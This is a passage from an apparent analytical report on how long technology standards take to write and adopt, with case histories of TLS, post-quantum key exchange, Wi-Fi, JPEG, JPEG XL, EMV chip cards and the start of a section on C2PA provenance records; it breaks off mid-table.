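Huitema, like McQuistin and colleagues, avoids censoring by grouping documents by year of publication, when the full duration of each is known. This can create a false trend. The projects in the example all began on the same day, but the standard published in 2022 took two years, the one in 2023 took three, the one in 2025 took five and the one in 2028 took eight, so the committee seems to be getting slower.

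A burst of new drafts around 2000 could have had a similar effect on the IETF's figures, but it can't explain the whole slowdown. Simcoe grouped drafts by the year they began and still found an increase, from 490 days for standards begun in 1993 to 1,002 days for those begun in 2001. Huston also found that the number of new drafts had been fairly steady since about 2003, so the effect of an earlier burst should have faded by 2018.

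### Applying the results to other standards bodies

The IETF's median of about three years may not hold for ISO, IEC, CEN, CENELEC or the IEEE, whose voting procedures are more formal. ISO's 36-month figure is a limit, not a measured duration. The European Commission's six-year average is nearly double the IETF median, but the two may not cover the same steps.

ISO automatically cancels late projects, which will also affect future measurements of how long standards take. The average duration of surviving projects will look good even if ISO cancels many others, so a fair assessment will have to count cancellations too.

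## Case histories of network standards: TLS and Wi-Fi

The IETF's median of about three years covers only the writing of a document. Measuring how long adoption takes requires tracking individual standards after publication. TLS, which encrypts web traffic, and Wi-Fi are good examples because each has gone through several versions in about three decades.

### From SSL to TLS 1.3

When someone opens a secure website, the browser and the web server first exchange a few messages, called a handshake, to agree on an encryption key and prove the server's identity. Transport Layer Security (TLS) specifies the handshake and the encryption that follows. A connection can use a new version of TLS only if both the browser and the server support it.

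TLS grew out of SSL, which Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, wrote for its own products. The IETF took over the work in 1996 and named later versions TLS.

| Version | First IETF draft | Publication | Use by half of encrypted connections or sites | Formal retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL 2.0 | None | 1995 | No good data | 2011 |
| SSL 3.0 | None | 1996 | No good data | 2015 |
| TLS 1.0 | 1996 | January 1999 | By 2012 | 2021 |
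| TLS 1.1 | By 2002 | April 2006 | Never, by connections | 2021 |
| TLS 1.2 | 2006 | August 2008 | Not before 2013 | Still valid |
| TLS 1.3 | 17 April 2014 | 10 August 2018 | By 2021 | Current version |

Old versions lasted a long time. The IETF retired SSL 3.0 only after researchers showed in 2014, 18 years after its release, that an attacker could use it to steal login details. TLS 1.0 remained formally valid for 22 years, although browser makers had mostly disabled it by the time the IETF retired it.

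The table counts only encrypted traffic, which was a small part of the web for many years. Firefox users did not load half of their web pages over encrypted connections until about early 2017, some 22 years after SSL 2.0. For most of that time, a website owner had to buy a certificate, install it and remember to renew it. Cloudflare (2026), which carries traffic for millions of websites, says it began offering free certificates in 2014, and other free services followed. By 2025, more than 95% of connections in the company's data were encrypted, according to heise online's *Cloudflare Report*. Persuading website owners to encrypt at all took much longer than moving them from one version of the protocol to the next.

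### What filled the four years of TLS 1.3

TLS 1.3 was in Huitema's sample of RFCs from 2018, so its dates are available stage by stage.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Working group | 17 April 2014 to 15 February 2018 | 1,400 |
| Review by the wider IETF | 15 February to 21 March 2018 | 34 |
| Editing and waiting | 21 March to 14 June 2018 | 85 |
| Authors' final check | 14 June to 10 August 2018 | 57 |

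The whole process took 1,576 days, or nearly four years and four months, and the working group accounted for 89% of it. The group produced 29 drafts. (Some accounts give 28, because the numbering starts at zero.)

Part of the time spent on TLS 1.3 went into proofs. Researchers had found many of the serious flaws in earlier versions after millions of people were using them. For TLS 1.3, they analysed the drafts while the group could still change the design. A formal proof starts with a mathematical description of the protocol and of an attacker who can read, alter and insert messages. It then shows that the attacker can't learn the key or impersonate the server. A proof applies only to the design it describes, so researchers may have to redo the work when a later draft changes the handshake.

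Engineers also built the protocol while they were writing its specification. Huitema counted 21 implementations on the project's list, and working group participants tested several of them during the drafting. Offices, schools and network operators often place firewalls and similar equipment between users and the internet. When the specification was almost ready, the tests showed that some of these devices blocked connections that didn't look like older versions of TLS. Engineers use the term *ossification* when equipment already in the network makes it impractical to change a protocol in ways its design allows.

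Replacing all that equipment would have taken years, so the group made the new protocol look like the old one. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2018) keeps the number for TLS 1.2 in the field that old equipment checks and moves the real version number to an extension. A browser can also send a few meaningless values to make the handshake resemble one from TLS 1.2.

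The banking industry raised objections late in the process, according to The SSL Store's *The IETF has FINALLY published TLS 1.3 as RFC 8446* (2018). Some banks monitored their own networks by giving their inspection equipment a copy of the server's key. TLS 1.3 removed the type of key exchange that made this possible. The IETF approved the protocol anyway. The final review took only 34 days, so the objections can't have delayed it much at that stage.

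Even the last two months were mostly careful checking. The editors were trying out a new tool, and the author and a senior IETF engineer reviewed every proposed edit, because a small wording change might have altered a protocol that had already been analysed. Much of the delay to TLS 1.3 went into gathering evidence that the design was secure and would work on real networks. Little of it resembled the war of attrition in the economic models.

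### Why TLS 1.3 spread faster than TLS 1.2

TLS 1.2 took only about two years to write, but the main desktop browsers didn't turn it on by default until 2013 and early 2014, so adoption took at least about five years. Network effects gave browser makers and website operators little reason to move first.

By contrast, companies were using TLS 1.3 before it was finished. Cloudflare had supported it since 2016. When the IETF published the final text, Firefox and Chrome had already released draft versions of the protocol, and Cloudflare, Google and Facebook were running it on their servers, according to a Mozilla engineer quoted by SecurityWeek. About 5% of Firefox connections used it then, compared with more than half of Facebook's traffic. Facebook controlled both its servers and its mobile apps, so it could upgrade both ends of a connection itself. By 2021, most of the million most popular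 web servers preferred TLS 1.3, so adoption took about three years or less.

The most likely explanation is that fewer people had to make a decision. By 2018, most people used one of a handful of browsers that updated themselves every few weeks, and a few large companies ran the servers for millions of websites. A shopkeeper whose site used Cloudflare could move to TLS 1.3 without knowing it existed. Early adopters also risked little, because a browser and a server that don't both support the new version normally fall back on the old one.

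Speed could be another explanation. TLS 1.3 needs one fewer round trip between browser and server before data can flow, so companies had a commercial reason to want it. The next big change to TLS makes the handshake larger, which offers a way to tell the two explanations apart.

### Post-quantum encryption before the standard

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the method that browsers and servers have long used to agree on a key. No such computer exists yet, but someone could record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later. Post-quantum key exchange is meant to prevent this. Most browsers now use a hybrid that combines a traditional method, X25519, with a newer one, ML-KEM. The hybrid stays secure as long as either method does, but it requires the browser to send 1,216 bytes of key data, compared with 32 bytes for X25519 alone.

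The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose ML-KEM through a public competition, and the IETF then had to specify how to use it in TLS. The shares below are of human traffic to Cloudflare's network, which is a large part of the web but not all.

| Date | Event | Share using post-quantum key exchange |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Google runs its first experiment in Chrome | |
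| October 2022 | Cloudflare turns it on for nearly all customers' sites | |
| January 2024 | | Under 3% |
| March 2024 | Chrome turns it on for desktop computers | |
| August 2024 | NIST publishes the final ML-KEM standard | |
| January 2025 | | 29% |
| March 2025 | IETF working group issues its first draft for TLS | |
| October 2025 | Apple begins its rollout | Just over 50% |
| February 2026 | | Over 60% |
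| August 2026 | IETF publishes the standard for TLS | |
| December 2026 | | 73% |

Most of these dates come from Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). The shares for January 2024 and February 2026 come from Cloudflare's *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026). The January 2025 share comes from InfoQ (2025), and the latest share comes from GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026).

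Kwiatkowski and three co-authors posted the first working-group draft on 23 March 2025, and the IETF published the standard nearly 17 months later, on 10 August 2026. Drafting took longer if one counts an earlier draft that the same authors posted as individuals. More than half of Cloudflare's human traffic already used the method in late October 2025, over nine months before publication.

The rules for TLS allow a company to add a key exchange method without an RFC. The method needs a registered number so that browsers and servers can refer to it, but an RFC is necessary only to mark the method as recommended. By May 2026, *Post-quantum hybrid ECDHE-MLKEM Key Agreement for TLSv1.3* (Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, 2026) described the hybrid it was proposing as "widely deployed".

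But the fast growth came after years of little progress. In 2018, Google and Cloudflare tested an earlier method with keys of similar size, and a small but significant fraction of users lost their connections. The browser's first message had almost always fitted into one network packet, but the larger keys split it across two, which some equipment couldn't handle. Cloudflare estimates that Chrome would have begun its rollout about five years earlier without this problem. The technology reached half of the traffic more than nine years after Google's first experiment.

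Browsers also moved much faster than servers. Many websites on Cloudflare's network keep their original content on a separate machine, the origin server, which the site's owner usually manages. In October 2025, when half of visitors' connections to Cloudflare were post-quantum, only 3.7% of origin servers supported the method. By February 2026, the figures were over 60% and about 10%. This is the best evidence that central control matters, because the two sides used the same technology and differed only in how many people had to act. A speed advantage can't explain the fast growth among browsers either, since the hybrid adds data to the handshake.

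Website certificates, which prove a server's identity, are further behind. They need post-quantum signatures, which are much larger than current ones, and the organisations that issue certificates must first buy new hardware and have it audited. In October 2025, no public website certificate was post-quantum. GeekRadar reports that Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue a new kind of certificate by the end of March 2027. In December 2026, Cloudflare (2026) moved its target for completing the whole transition from 2029 to 2027, citing AI-accelerated research as a reason for the urgency.

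### Wi-Fi from 1985 to the home

Wi-Fi began with a May 1985 decision by the US Federal Communications Commission to let companies sell certain low-power radio devices that people could use without a licence, in bands where microwave ovens and industrial heaters already caused interference. Several companies then built wireless networks that couldn't communicate with each other. In 1988, NCR, which made cash registers and wanted to connect them without cables, asked the IEEE for a common standard. The IEEE's 802.11 working group started in 1990 and finished its first standard in June 1997, 12 years after the commission's decision.

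That first standard ran at only 1 to 2 megabits per second. It also allowed three transmission methods, two using radio and one using infrared light, so two products could both follow the standard and still not work together. In September 1999, the IEEE approved 802.11b, which used a single radio method and reached 11 megabits per second. Apple had announced a laptop with optional 802.11b wireless two months earlier. That year, a group of companies also founded what is now the Wi-Fi Alliance, which tests products and certifies that they work together.

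Household adoption took another decade or so. The market research firm Strategy Analytics estimated that 61% of US households, but only a quarter of households worldwide, had Wi-Fi at the end of 2011. The US must have passed the halfway mark a little earlier, roughly 13 years after the first standard. Adoption depended on more than the standard, since a home network is of little use without a broadband connection and a portable device.

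Cliffipedia's *IEEE 802.11bn*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, lists the later versions.

| Standard | Consumer name | Year | Maximum speed (megabits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 802.11 | | 1997 | 2 |
| 802.11b | | 1999 | 11 |
| 802.11g | | 2003 | 54 |
| 802.11n | Wi-Fi 4 | 2009 | 600 |
| 802.11ac | Wi-Fi 5 | 2013 | 6,933 |
| 802.11ax | Wi-Fi 6 | 2021 | 9,608 |
| 802.11be | Wi-Fi 7 | 2024 | 23,059 |

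### The dispute over 802.11n

The IEEE approved the 802.11n project in September 2003. Two groups of companies soon proposed rival designs. Both groups included chipmakers, with Intel and Atheros in one and Broadcom and Texas Instruments in the other. A proposal needed 75% of the votes, so either group could block the other. In 2005 neither could win, which is close to the deadlock that the economic models describe.

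Several of the largest chip makers broke the deadlock by negotiating outside the committee. In October 2005, companies from both sides formed a consortium and wrote a joint specification, which became the basis of the first full draft. But in May 2006, only 46.6% approved the draft, and voters submitted about 12,000 comments. The second draft passed in March 2007, but the group still had so much to do that it applied to the IEEE for an extension that May.

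Shops had been selling "pre-N" routers since 2004, and buyers couldn't be sure that one brand would work with another. In June 2007, the Wi-Fi Alliance began certifying products against the second draft of the standard, just over two years before the IEEE approved the final version in September 2009. The final version kept the core of the draft, and products with the earlier certification continued to work with new ones.

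The certification programme did some of the job of a finished standard by giving manufacturers a fixed text and a test, and buyers a label they could trust. This worked because the remaining arguments were mostly about details and optional features. Certifying the first draft, which more than half of voters rejected, would have been much riskier.

### Wi-Fi 7 and Wi-Fi 8

Certifying products before the standard is finished has since become normal. The IEEE approved the project for 802.11be, or Wi-Fi 7, on 21 March 2019, with permission to run until the end of 2023. In 2023, after 15 significant revisions, the working group considered 80% of the draft stable and asked the IEEE for more time. The IEEE published the standard on 22 July 2025, six years and four months after the project began. The Wi-Fi Alliance had started certifying products in January 2024, about 18 months before publication.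 The official name, 802.11be-2024, uses the year of approval, so dating the standard by its name understates the time it took to publish.

The next generation, 802.11bn or Wi-Fi 8, aims mainly to improve reliability. The IEEE project's goals include cutting the longest delays by 25% and losing 25% less data, and new equipment must also work alongside older devices. The project began in July 2023, and final approval is scheduled for May 2028, nearly five years later. In May 2025, a motion to send the first full draft to a vote failed, and the vote started two months late.

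The second draft passed its ballot by September 2026, but voters submitted more than 8,000 comments. The group resolved about a fifth of them that month, according to the IEEE, and has scheduled the third draft for January 2027. It has also approved the second draft for sale, so outside companies can buy it long before the final text is finished.

The same working group is adding post-quantum encryption to Wi-Fi. The group's first draft passed a ballot in 2026 with 651 comments. By then, most of the traffic Cloudflare measures already used post-quantum key exchange. Encryption between a laptop and a router is therefore behind encryption between a browser and a website in adopting post-quantum methods, though both face the same threat.

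### How much faster later versions spread

The adoption times below use different measures, so small differences between them mean little.

| Technology | Drafting time | Adoption time | Measure of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web encryption (from SSL 2.0) | No committee | About 22 years | Pages loaded in Firefox |
| First Wi-Fi standard | About 7 years | About 13 years | US households |
| TLS 1.2 | About 2 years | At least 5 years | Encrypted connections |
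| TLS 1.3 | 4 years 4 months | About 3 years or less | Popular web servers |
| Post-quantum key exchange in TLS | 1 year 5 months | Minus 9 months | Human traffic to Cloudflare |

The first version of a technology has no existing market, but later versions can use the equipment, update systems and certification programmes from earlier ones. Adoption became faster even though drafting didn't consistently speed up. TLS 1.3, for example, took about twice as long to write as TLS 1.2 but spread sooner. The post-quantum figure is the least typical because it describes an addition to TLS 1.3 that most users received in a software update. A change that requires new hardware, such as a new Wi-Fi generation, can't spread that quickly.

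Products that arrive early can also make the standard worse. Chrome's first post-quantum rollout used Kyber, the forerunner of ML-KEM. Companies that had adopted Kyber had to switch to the final version, and the IETF's standard now discourages the old one. Post-quantum certificates posed a harder problem. Almost everyone agreed that the best way to store the private key a server uses to sign messages was as a 32-byte seed, but some vendors had already created keys without keeping the seeds. The IETF couldn't agree on one format, so it allowed three. That decision and an argument about another part of the signature method together took almost a year.

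## Case histories of JPEG images and EMV chip cards

TLS 1.3 reached most people through a browser update, so hardly anyone had to decide to adopt it. The JPEG image format and EMV, the standard for chip payment cards, could not spread that way, yet both are now almost universal. JPEG spread because programmers could build it into their products for free. EMV required new cards and shop terminals, and it barely spread in the United States until a financial penalty was about to take effect.

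### How the committee chose a method

In the early 1980s, telephone companies wanted to add photographs to videotex, a forerunner of the web that displayed text and simple graphics on a television or terminal. Hudson, Léger and colleagues recall in *JPEG-1 standard 25 years* (2018) that a full-screen picture was 828 kilobytes and took 104 seconds to send over a digital telephone line. The aim was to compress the file to a sixteenth of that size so it would arrive in about six seconds.

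About 15 engineers founded the Joint Photographic Experts Group, or JPEG, in November 1986. They came from committees of ISO and CCITT, now the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), but they took part as individuals and made their own rules. Hudson and colleagues count ten candidate methods at the start, while Sebestyén (2020) counts 12 in *Some little-known aspects of the history of the JPEG still picture-coding standard*. In June 1987 the group cut the list to three, which teams led by Europe, the United States and Japan then refined.

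The final test took place in Copenhagen in January 1988. Viewers compared compressed versions of five photographs with the originals. Nobody had used these photographs to tune the methods. Each team also had to show that an ordinary PC could decode a picture as fast as a digital telephone line delivered it. The European method produced the best pictures at every level of compression. Its pictures were excellent at about 20 to 1, and with milder compression viewers couldn't tell them from the originals.

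The winning method divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from a flat tone to very fine detail, and rounds the amount of each pattern. The eye is least sensitive to fine detail, so the method usually rounds that most. If the rounding step for a smooth pattern is 10, an amount of 37 becomes 4 steps, which the viewer's computer turns back into 40. If the step for a fine pattern is 50, an amount of 12 becomes zero. Most of the 64 numbers end up at or near zero, and a short code can represent a whole run of zeros.

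Choosing this method took only 14 months. In the economic models, companies hold out when the winner stands to gain much more than the loser, and JPEG's members had removed much of that difference. From the beginning they wanted the core of the standard to be free of patent fees, partly because it had to compete with free fax methods. They had also agreed on the tests before they saw the results. Both histories come from members of the group, who may remember less conflict than there was, but the dates are consistent with their accounts.

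### The wait for approval

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1986 | The group forms |
| January 1988 | It chooses a compression method |
| August 1990 | The technical text is stable |
| October 1991 | Free JPEG software appears |
| September 1992 | CCITT approves the standard |
| February 1993 | The Mosaic web browser supports JPEG |
| February 1994 | ISO and IEC publish the standard |

The group needed three years and nine months to produce a stable text. ISO and IEC published it three and a half years after that. Sebestyén blames their three-step approval process and the work of rewriting the text in a new format that ISO, IEC and CCITT were introducing for joint standards. Measured from the group's formation, drafting time was just under six years to CCITT's approval and more than seven to publication by ISO and IEC. (Hudson and colleagues date ISO's approval to November 1994, but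 Sebestyén's timeline is more detailed and gives the day the final ballot closed, 28 January.)

The wait did little harm, because outsiders could already work from the draft. In late 1990 the programmer Tom Lane and a few others, who called themselves the Independent JPEG Group, obtained paper copies from the American standards secretariat. They released free software for reading and writing JPEG pictures on 7 October 1991, more than 11 months before CCITT approved the standard. Lane later told Sebestyén that he didn't recall having to change the software to comply with the final version.

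### Free software and a missing file format

Anyone could build Lane's software into a product, including a commercial one, without paying or rewriting the difficult parts. This was possible only because the baseline, the core method that every JPEG program of this type must support, was also free of patent fees. Arithmetic coding, an optional feature of the standard, would have made files about 6% smaller, but IBM, AT&T and Mitsubishi held patents on it. Although the companies had promised licences on reasonable terms, the Independent JPEG Group removed the feature, and it never became popular.

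The group's members could give up their own fees to keep the baseline free, but they couldn't bind outsiders, and the patent policies of ISO and CCITT didn't require free licences. Around 2000, when JPEG was already the dominant format, several companies claimed to own patents on the baseline and went to court. Those patents have all since expired.

The standard specified how to compress a picture, but not how to store it in a file or which colours the numbers stood for. The committee knowingly left these details out because it expected arguments over them to delay everything else. In late 1991, about 40 representatives of computer, telecommunications and imaging companies met at C-Cube Microsystems, a chip maker, and agreed on a minimal file format called JFIF, so that a picture saved by one program would open correctly in another.

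The official alternative, SPIFF, came out in 1996. Its designers made it compatible with JFIF, but Sebestyén considers it "too complex and too late". Camera makers had backed out of an agreement to share a format with SPIFF and released their own, EXIF, in 1995. EXIF adds details such as the date and exposure to a JPEG file, and other software can add a C2PA record of where the picture came from. ISO and IEC adopted JFIF as a standard in 2013, about two decades after it came into wide use.

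### From videotex to the web

The Mosaic browser included JPEG five months after CCITT approved the standard and a year before ISO and IEC published it. Sebestyén thinks Mosaic's developers probably used the free software. The web then grew very quickly, and digital cameras and phones followed. By 2014, according to market figures that Hudson and colleagues quote, people were taking about a trillion digital photographs a year, nearly all of them in JPEG. There are no good data on when JPEG's share of digital pictures passed half, so its adoption time is uncertain.

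Most of CCITT's planned uses for JPEG failed. CCITT published a standard for colour pictures on a new generation of fax machines, but probably nobody ever built the machines. France put about 5,000 photographic videotex terminals into service before the web replaced them. The survivorship problem applies here too, because a history that starts from today's famous standards will miss cases like these.

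JPEG also shows that a standard can be technically outdated and still do its job. The committee chose blocks of 8 by 8 pixels to suit the small pictures and slow computers of the 1980s. Hudson and colleagues say 16 by 16 would probably suit high resolutions better. But people still look at photographs in much the same way, and JPEG is good enough for most people. Trillions of JPEG files already exist, which gives the makers of every new device another reason to support the format.

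### JPEG 2000 and JPEG XL

From 1997 to 2004, the committee tried to improve on JPEG with JPEG 2000. The new standard replaces JPEG's blocks with wavelets, a mathematical method that describes a picture at several resolutions. This avoids the visible squares in heavily compressed JPEGs. The committee had considered wavelets in the 1980s, but computers were too slow for them.

The mass market never switched from JPEG to JPEG 2000. Hudson and colleagues explain that JPEG 2000 pictures were only a little better, while the software was more complex and the patent position was unclear at first. Device makers had also already built JPEG into their products. Digital cinemas, hospitals and libraries did adopt JPEG 2000. A library might keep its master copies in JPEG 2000 and convert them to another format when someone views them in a browser.

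JPEG XL, the committee's more recent format, came closer to failing altogether.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The committee approves the final draft of the file format |
| May to July 2021 | Chrome and then Firefox add experimental support, switched off by default |
| March 2022 | ISO and IEC publish the standard |
| October 2022 | The Chrome team announces that it will remove support |
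| 2023 | Apple adds partial support to Safari |
| Late 2025 | The Chrome team changes its mind |
| October 2026 | Chrome and Firefox support JPEG XL by default |

The dates for 2021 and 2022 come mostly from Cloudinary, a company that processes images for websites. When the Chrome team removed JPEG XL, it cited too little interest in the format and too little benefit over existing ones. The blog post *Google kills JPEG XL* reproduces the full message and dismisses the reasons as excuses, noting that Facebook, Adobe and Intel had backed the format. The argument about interest was at least partly circular. Websites have little reason to publish pictures that most visitors can't see, so low use of a format that browsers have switched off is weak evidence of low interest.

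The browser makers had a better reason to be careful, because a browser decodes pictures from any website its user visits, and a mistake in the decoder can let a malicious picture take control of the program. According to Mozilla's *Intent to Ship*, the original JPEG XL decoder had 100,000 lines of C++, a language in which such mistakes are easy to make. Publishing the standard had not produced a decoder that browser makers trusted, so Mozilla, which makes Firefox, promised to support the format if Google's researchers wrote a fast decoder in Rust, a language that prevents many of these mistakes. They did, and both Firefox and Chrome now use it.

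The Chrome team also argued that the benefits were too small, but that depends on which format JPEG XL is compared with. Chrome for Developers' *Shipping JPEG XL in Chrome* gives a 30–50% improvement in compression over JPEG. But browsers also support AVIF, another modern format, which Firefox has had since 2021. When Mozilla saved a photograph of a fox in both formats at medium-high quality, the AVIF file was 116 kilobytes and the JPEG XL file was 134. JPEG XL was smaller only with lossless compression, at 1.45 megabytes against 1.76. One photograph isn't enough to show which format is better, though Mozilla also recommends AVIF for ordinary photographs on the web. JPEG XL can also shrink existing JPEG files without any loss of quality.

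The Chrome team says it changed its mind because of repeated requests from web developers. It also cited Safari's support and plans to use JPEG XL in PDF documents, according to DevClass' *Google’s Chromium team decides it will add JPEG XL support*. The team announced support from Chrome 155 on 6 October 2026. Firefox 158 followed on 13 October (MDN, *Firefox 158 release notes for developers*, 2026), one version later than Nikkel had planned in *Intent to ship* (2026). Nikkel, who announced the change for Mozilla, noted in August that Safari still couldn't play JPEG XL animations or display a picture progressively while it downloads.

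It therefore took about four years and seven months after publication for Chrome and Firefox to display JPEG XL by default. Websites still have to start using the format, so its adoption is not yet complete. The small number of browser makers helped TLS 1.3 spread quickly, but it also meant that one team's decision could delay JPEG XL for years.

### EMV before the liability shift

EMV stands for Europay, Mastercard and Visa, the card companies that began developing a common chip-card standard in the 1990s. The magnetic stripe on an older card always contains the same data, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip contains a secret key and uses it to calculate a new code for each payment, so copying the data from one payment isn't enough to make another.

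The three companies published their first common specifications in the mid-1990s. French bank cards already had chips by then, but they used a national design, so French banks had to move to EMV later. British banks and shops introduced "chip and PIN" between about 2003 and 2006, while American banks and shops kept the magnetic stripe. When the number of EMV cards worldwide passed one billion, Electronic Payments International reported that the regional figures left out the United States because it had no chip-and-PIN devices in circulation.

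EMVCo collects adoption figures from the six card networks that now own it. A payment counts as EMV only if the card and the shop's terminal both use the chip, and the figures cover only payments made with the card present.

| Region | 2014–15 | 2015–16 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe Zone 1 (mainly Western and Northern Europe) | | 97.6% | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Canada, Latin America and the Caribbean | 87.0% | 88.8% | 93.8% | 98.2% |
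| Africa and the Middle East | 83.8% | 89.9% | 93.0% | 99.4% |
| Europe Zone 2 (mainly Russia, other former Soviet republics and the Balkans) | | | 91.8% | |
| Asia | 33.6% | 57.9% | 68.2% | |
| United States | | 7.2% | 53.5% | |

The 2018 shares come from Digital Transactions' *Chip Cards Make Gains, but the U.S. Still Lags*, and the 2022 shares come from RFID Roundup's *More than 93% of card present payments worldwide were made using EMV* (2023). The earlier shares come from two FF News reports, including *59% of Card-Present Transactions Globally Use EMV® Chip Technology*.

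Worldwide, EMV's share of card payments rose from 32% in 2014 to 42.4% in the year to June 2016 and 58.9% in the year after that, passing half about 20 years after the first specifications. By the end of 2025 it was above 97%, according to EMVCo. EMV's share of cards in issue has grown more slowly, to a little over 70% at the end of 2025, presumably because people rarely or never use many of the cards without a chip.

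### How the liability shift works

In October 2015, the card networks changed their American rules on who pays for counterfeit fraud. A typical case goes like this:

1. A thief copies the data from the magnetic stripe of a customer's card onto a blank one.
2. The thief uses the copy to buy a $500 television.
3. The customer notices the payment, and the bank that issued the real card refunds the $500.
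4. The network's rules decide whether the bank or the shop bears the loss.

Before the change, the bank normally bore it. Since then, the answer has depended on who had chip equipment.

| Customer's real card | Shop's terminal | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe only | Stripe only | Bank |
| Stripe only | Chip | Bank |
| Chip | Stripe only | Shop |
| Chip | Chip | Bank, but a copied stripe should rarely work |

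Only the third row is new. If one side has chip equipment and the other doesn't, the side without it bears the loss. The rule applies first to the shop's payment processor, which normally passes the loss on to the shop.

The old rule gave shops little reason to act, because they would have paid for new terminals while the banks saved money on fraud. If a terminal costs $600, an electronics shop that loses $3,000 a year to counterfeit cards under the new rule recovers the cost in about ten weeks. A café that loses $30 a year would need 20 years, so it might reasonably wait.

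But the café's losses may rise above $30, because as other shops install chip terminals, thieves have more reason to use copied cards in the shops that haven't. Network effects normally put the burden of switching on early adopters, as in Farrell and Saloner's model, but the liability shift puts more of it on late adopters.

### What happened to adoption and fraud

Before the shift, 0.03% of American card-present payments used EMV, according to EMVCo's first transaction figures, as reported by ATM Marketplace. The share was 7.2% in the year to June 2016, 31.4% in the following year and 53.5% in 2018. Visa recorded 175.6 million U.S. chip payments in November 2015 and 805.9 million a year later, according to Digital Transactions' *Visa Reports More Than 800 Million U.S. EMV Transactions in November*. The average chip payment fell from about $69 to $54 over that year, which suggests that chips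 were spreading to more everyday purchases.

The penalty probably mattered a great deal, because the specifications had existed for about two decades with almost no effect on American shops, and EMV accounted for more than half of payments about three years after the rule changed. But the penalty may not be the only cause. Large thefts of card data, such as the one at the retailer Target in 2013, had also put pressure on banks and shops. And EMV's share in Asia rose by 24 percentage points in a single year around the same time, which an American rule can't explain.

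The effect on fraud was more mixed. Visa reported that counterfeit losses at American shops with chip terminals fell by roughly three-quarters in about three years. This probably overstates the overall benefit, since some thieves will have moved to shops without the terminals. Others moved online, where buyers type in the card number and the chip offers no protection. In the United Kingdom, banking industry figures show that losses from online, telephone and mail-order fraud more than doubled between 2004 and 2008, as chip and PIN became normal. Online shopping was also growing quickly, so some of that increase would have happened anyway.

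EMVCo's figures don't show fraud moving online because they leave out online payments. EMV could reach 97% of the payments it was designed for while much of the fraud moved to payments it didn't cover.

### Free software and financial penalties

| | JPEG | JPEG XL | EMV in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| What adoption required | Free software | A safe decoder in each browser | New cards and terminals |
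| Who had to act | Any interested programmer | A few browser makers | Banks and shops across the country |
| What drove it | No fees, and the growth of the web | Requests from developers and a new decoder | The liability shift |
| Time taken | Five months from CCITT approval to a web browser | About four years and seven months from publication to default support in Chrome and Firefox | About two decades from the first specifications to half of card-present payments |

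The gap between the JPEG and EMV times is too large to be explained by differences in what they measure. One programmer could add JPEG to a product without waiting for permission, and this improved the product immediately. A shop that bought an EMV terminal gained little until customers had chip cards, and even then most of the savings went to the banks.

JPEG XL had a free decoder from early on, but free software alone wasn't enough. The original JPEG arrived when the web had no good way to show photographs, whereas JPEG XL had to compete with formats that already worked. A penalty wouldn't suit an image format either, because websites that ignore the format cause no loss that a rule could make them bear.

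The liability shift also came at the end of a long process. By October 2015, the specifications were about 20 years old, shops in other countries had used them for years, and American shops could buy terminals that worked. The shift shortened adoption time but not drafting time. If the networks had imposed it before finishing the specifications, shops would have faced the losses without any standard equipment to buy.

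## C2PA, the standard for recording where media came from

JPEG spread through free software, and EMV spread in American shops largely because of a financial penalty. The specification from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is free to use, and so is much of the software for it. But as with EMV, a company gains little by adopting it alone. A record of where a picture came from helps a viewer only if every program and website that handles the picture keeps the record. The specification is also more closely connected to AI than TLS or JPEG, because one of its main uses is to label AI-generated media.

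### How the record works

The public name for these records is Content Credentials. The C2PA specification uses a camera as its example, though editing programs and AI generators create records in much the same way:

1. The camera writes statements about the picture, such as the camera's model. C2PA calls these *assertions*.
2. The camera calculates a cryptographic hash of the picture, a short code that would almost certainly come out differently if anyone altered the picture.
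3. It lists the assertions, including the hash, in a *claim* and signs the claim with a secret key.
4. It embeds the assertions, claim and signature in the file as one unit, the *manifest*.

Anyone can then verify the file with free software, which recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. The software also checks the signature and who issued the signer's certificate. C2PA keeps a Trust List of organisations that issue certificates to makers of cameras and software.

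C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) explains the possible results of checking a file. "Valid" means nobody has tampered with the record or the content, but the signer may not be on the Trust List. "Trusted" means the signer is on that list. "No Content Credentials found" means the file never had a record or has lost it.

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street for a newspaper.

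| Step | What happens to the record | What the checking software reports |
|---|---|---|
| The photographer takes the picture | The camera embeds a manifest with its model, a thumbnail and a hash | Valid, or trusted if the camera's certificate qualifies |
| An editor crops it in a program that supports C2PA | The program keeps the first manifest and adds a second, with the crop and a new hash | Valid or trusted, with both steps in the history |
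| The newspaper's website shrinks it to fit phones | Ordinary resizing software writes a new file without the manifests | No Content Credentials found |
| A reader takes a screenshot and shares it | The screenshot is another new file | No Content Credentials found |

Nobody in this example meant to hide anything. If the resizing software had copied the old manifests into the smaller file, the hash would not have matched and the check would have failed. To keep the history intact, the website needs software that adds its own manifest.

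Even a trusted record doesn't prove that a picture is truthful. A photographer can stage a scene, or photograph a fake picture on a screen. C2PA's guiding principles limit the specification to checking whether a record belongs to the file, is correctly formed and hasn't been tampered with.

### Eleven versions in five years

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, a company that verifies photographs, founded C2PA on 22 February 2021. C2PA released a public draft on 1 September that year, finished version 1.0 in December and announced it on 26 January 2022. It therefore finished version 1.0 less than four months after the public draft and about ten months after the coalition's founding. The IETF's median drafting time is about three years.

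C2PA developed quickly partly because it reused existing standards where possible, a preference that C2PA (2025) describes as a key design goal. For instance, its certificates use the same format as those that prove a website's identity. The specification is also free of patent fees, so members probably had less to gain from insisting on their own designs than the companies in the economic models do.

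The table sets each version beside what image and video generators could do at about the same time.

| Version | Date | Main changes | State of AI generators |
|---|---|---|---|
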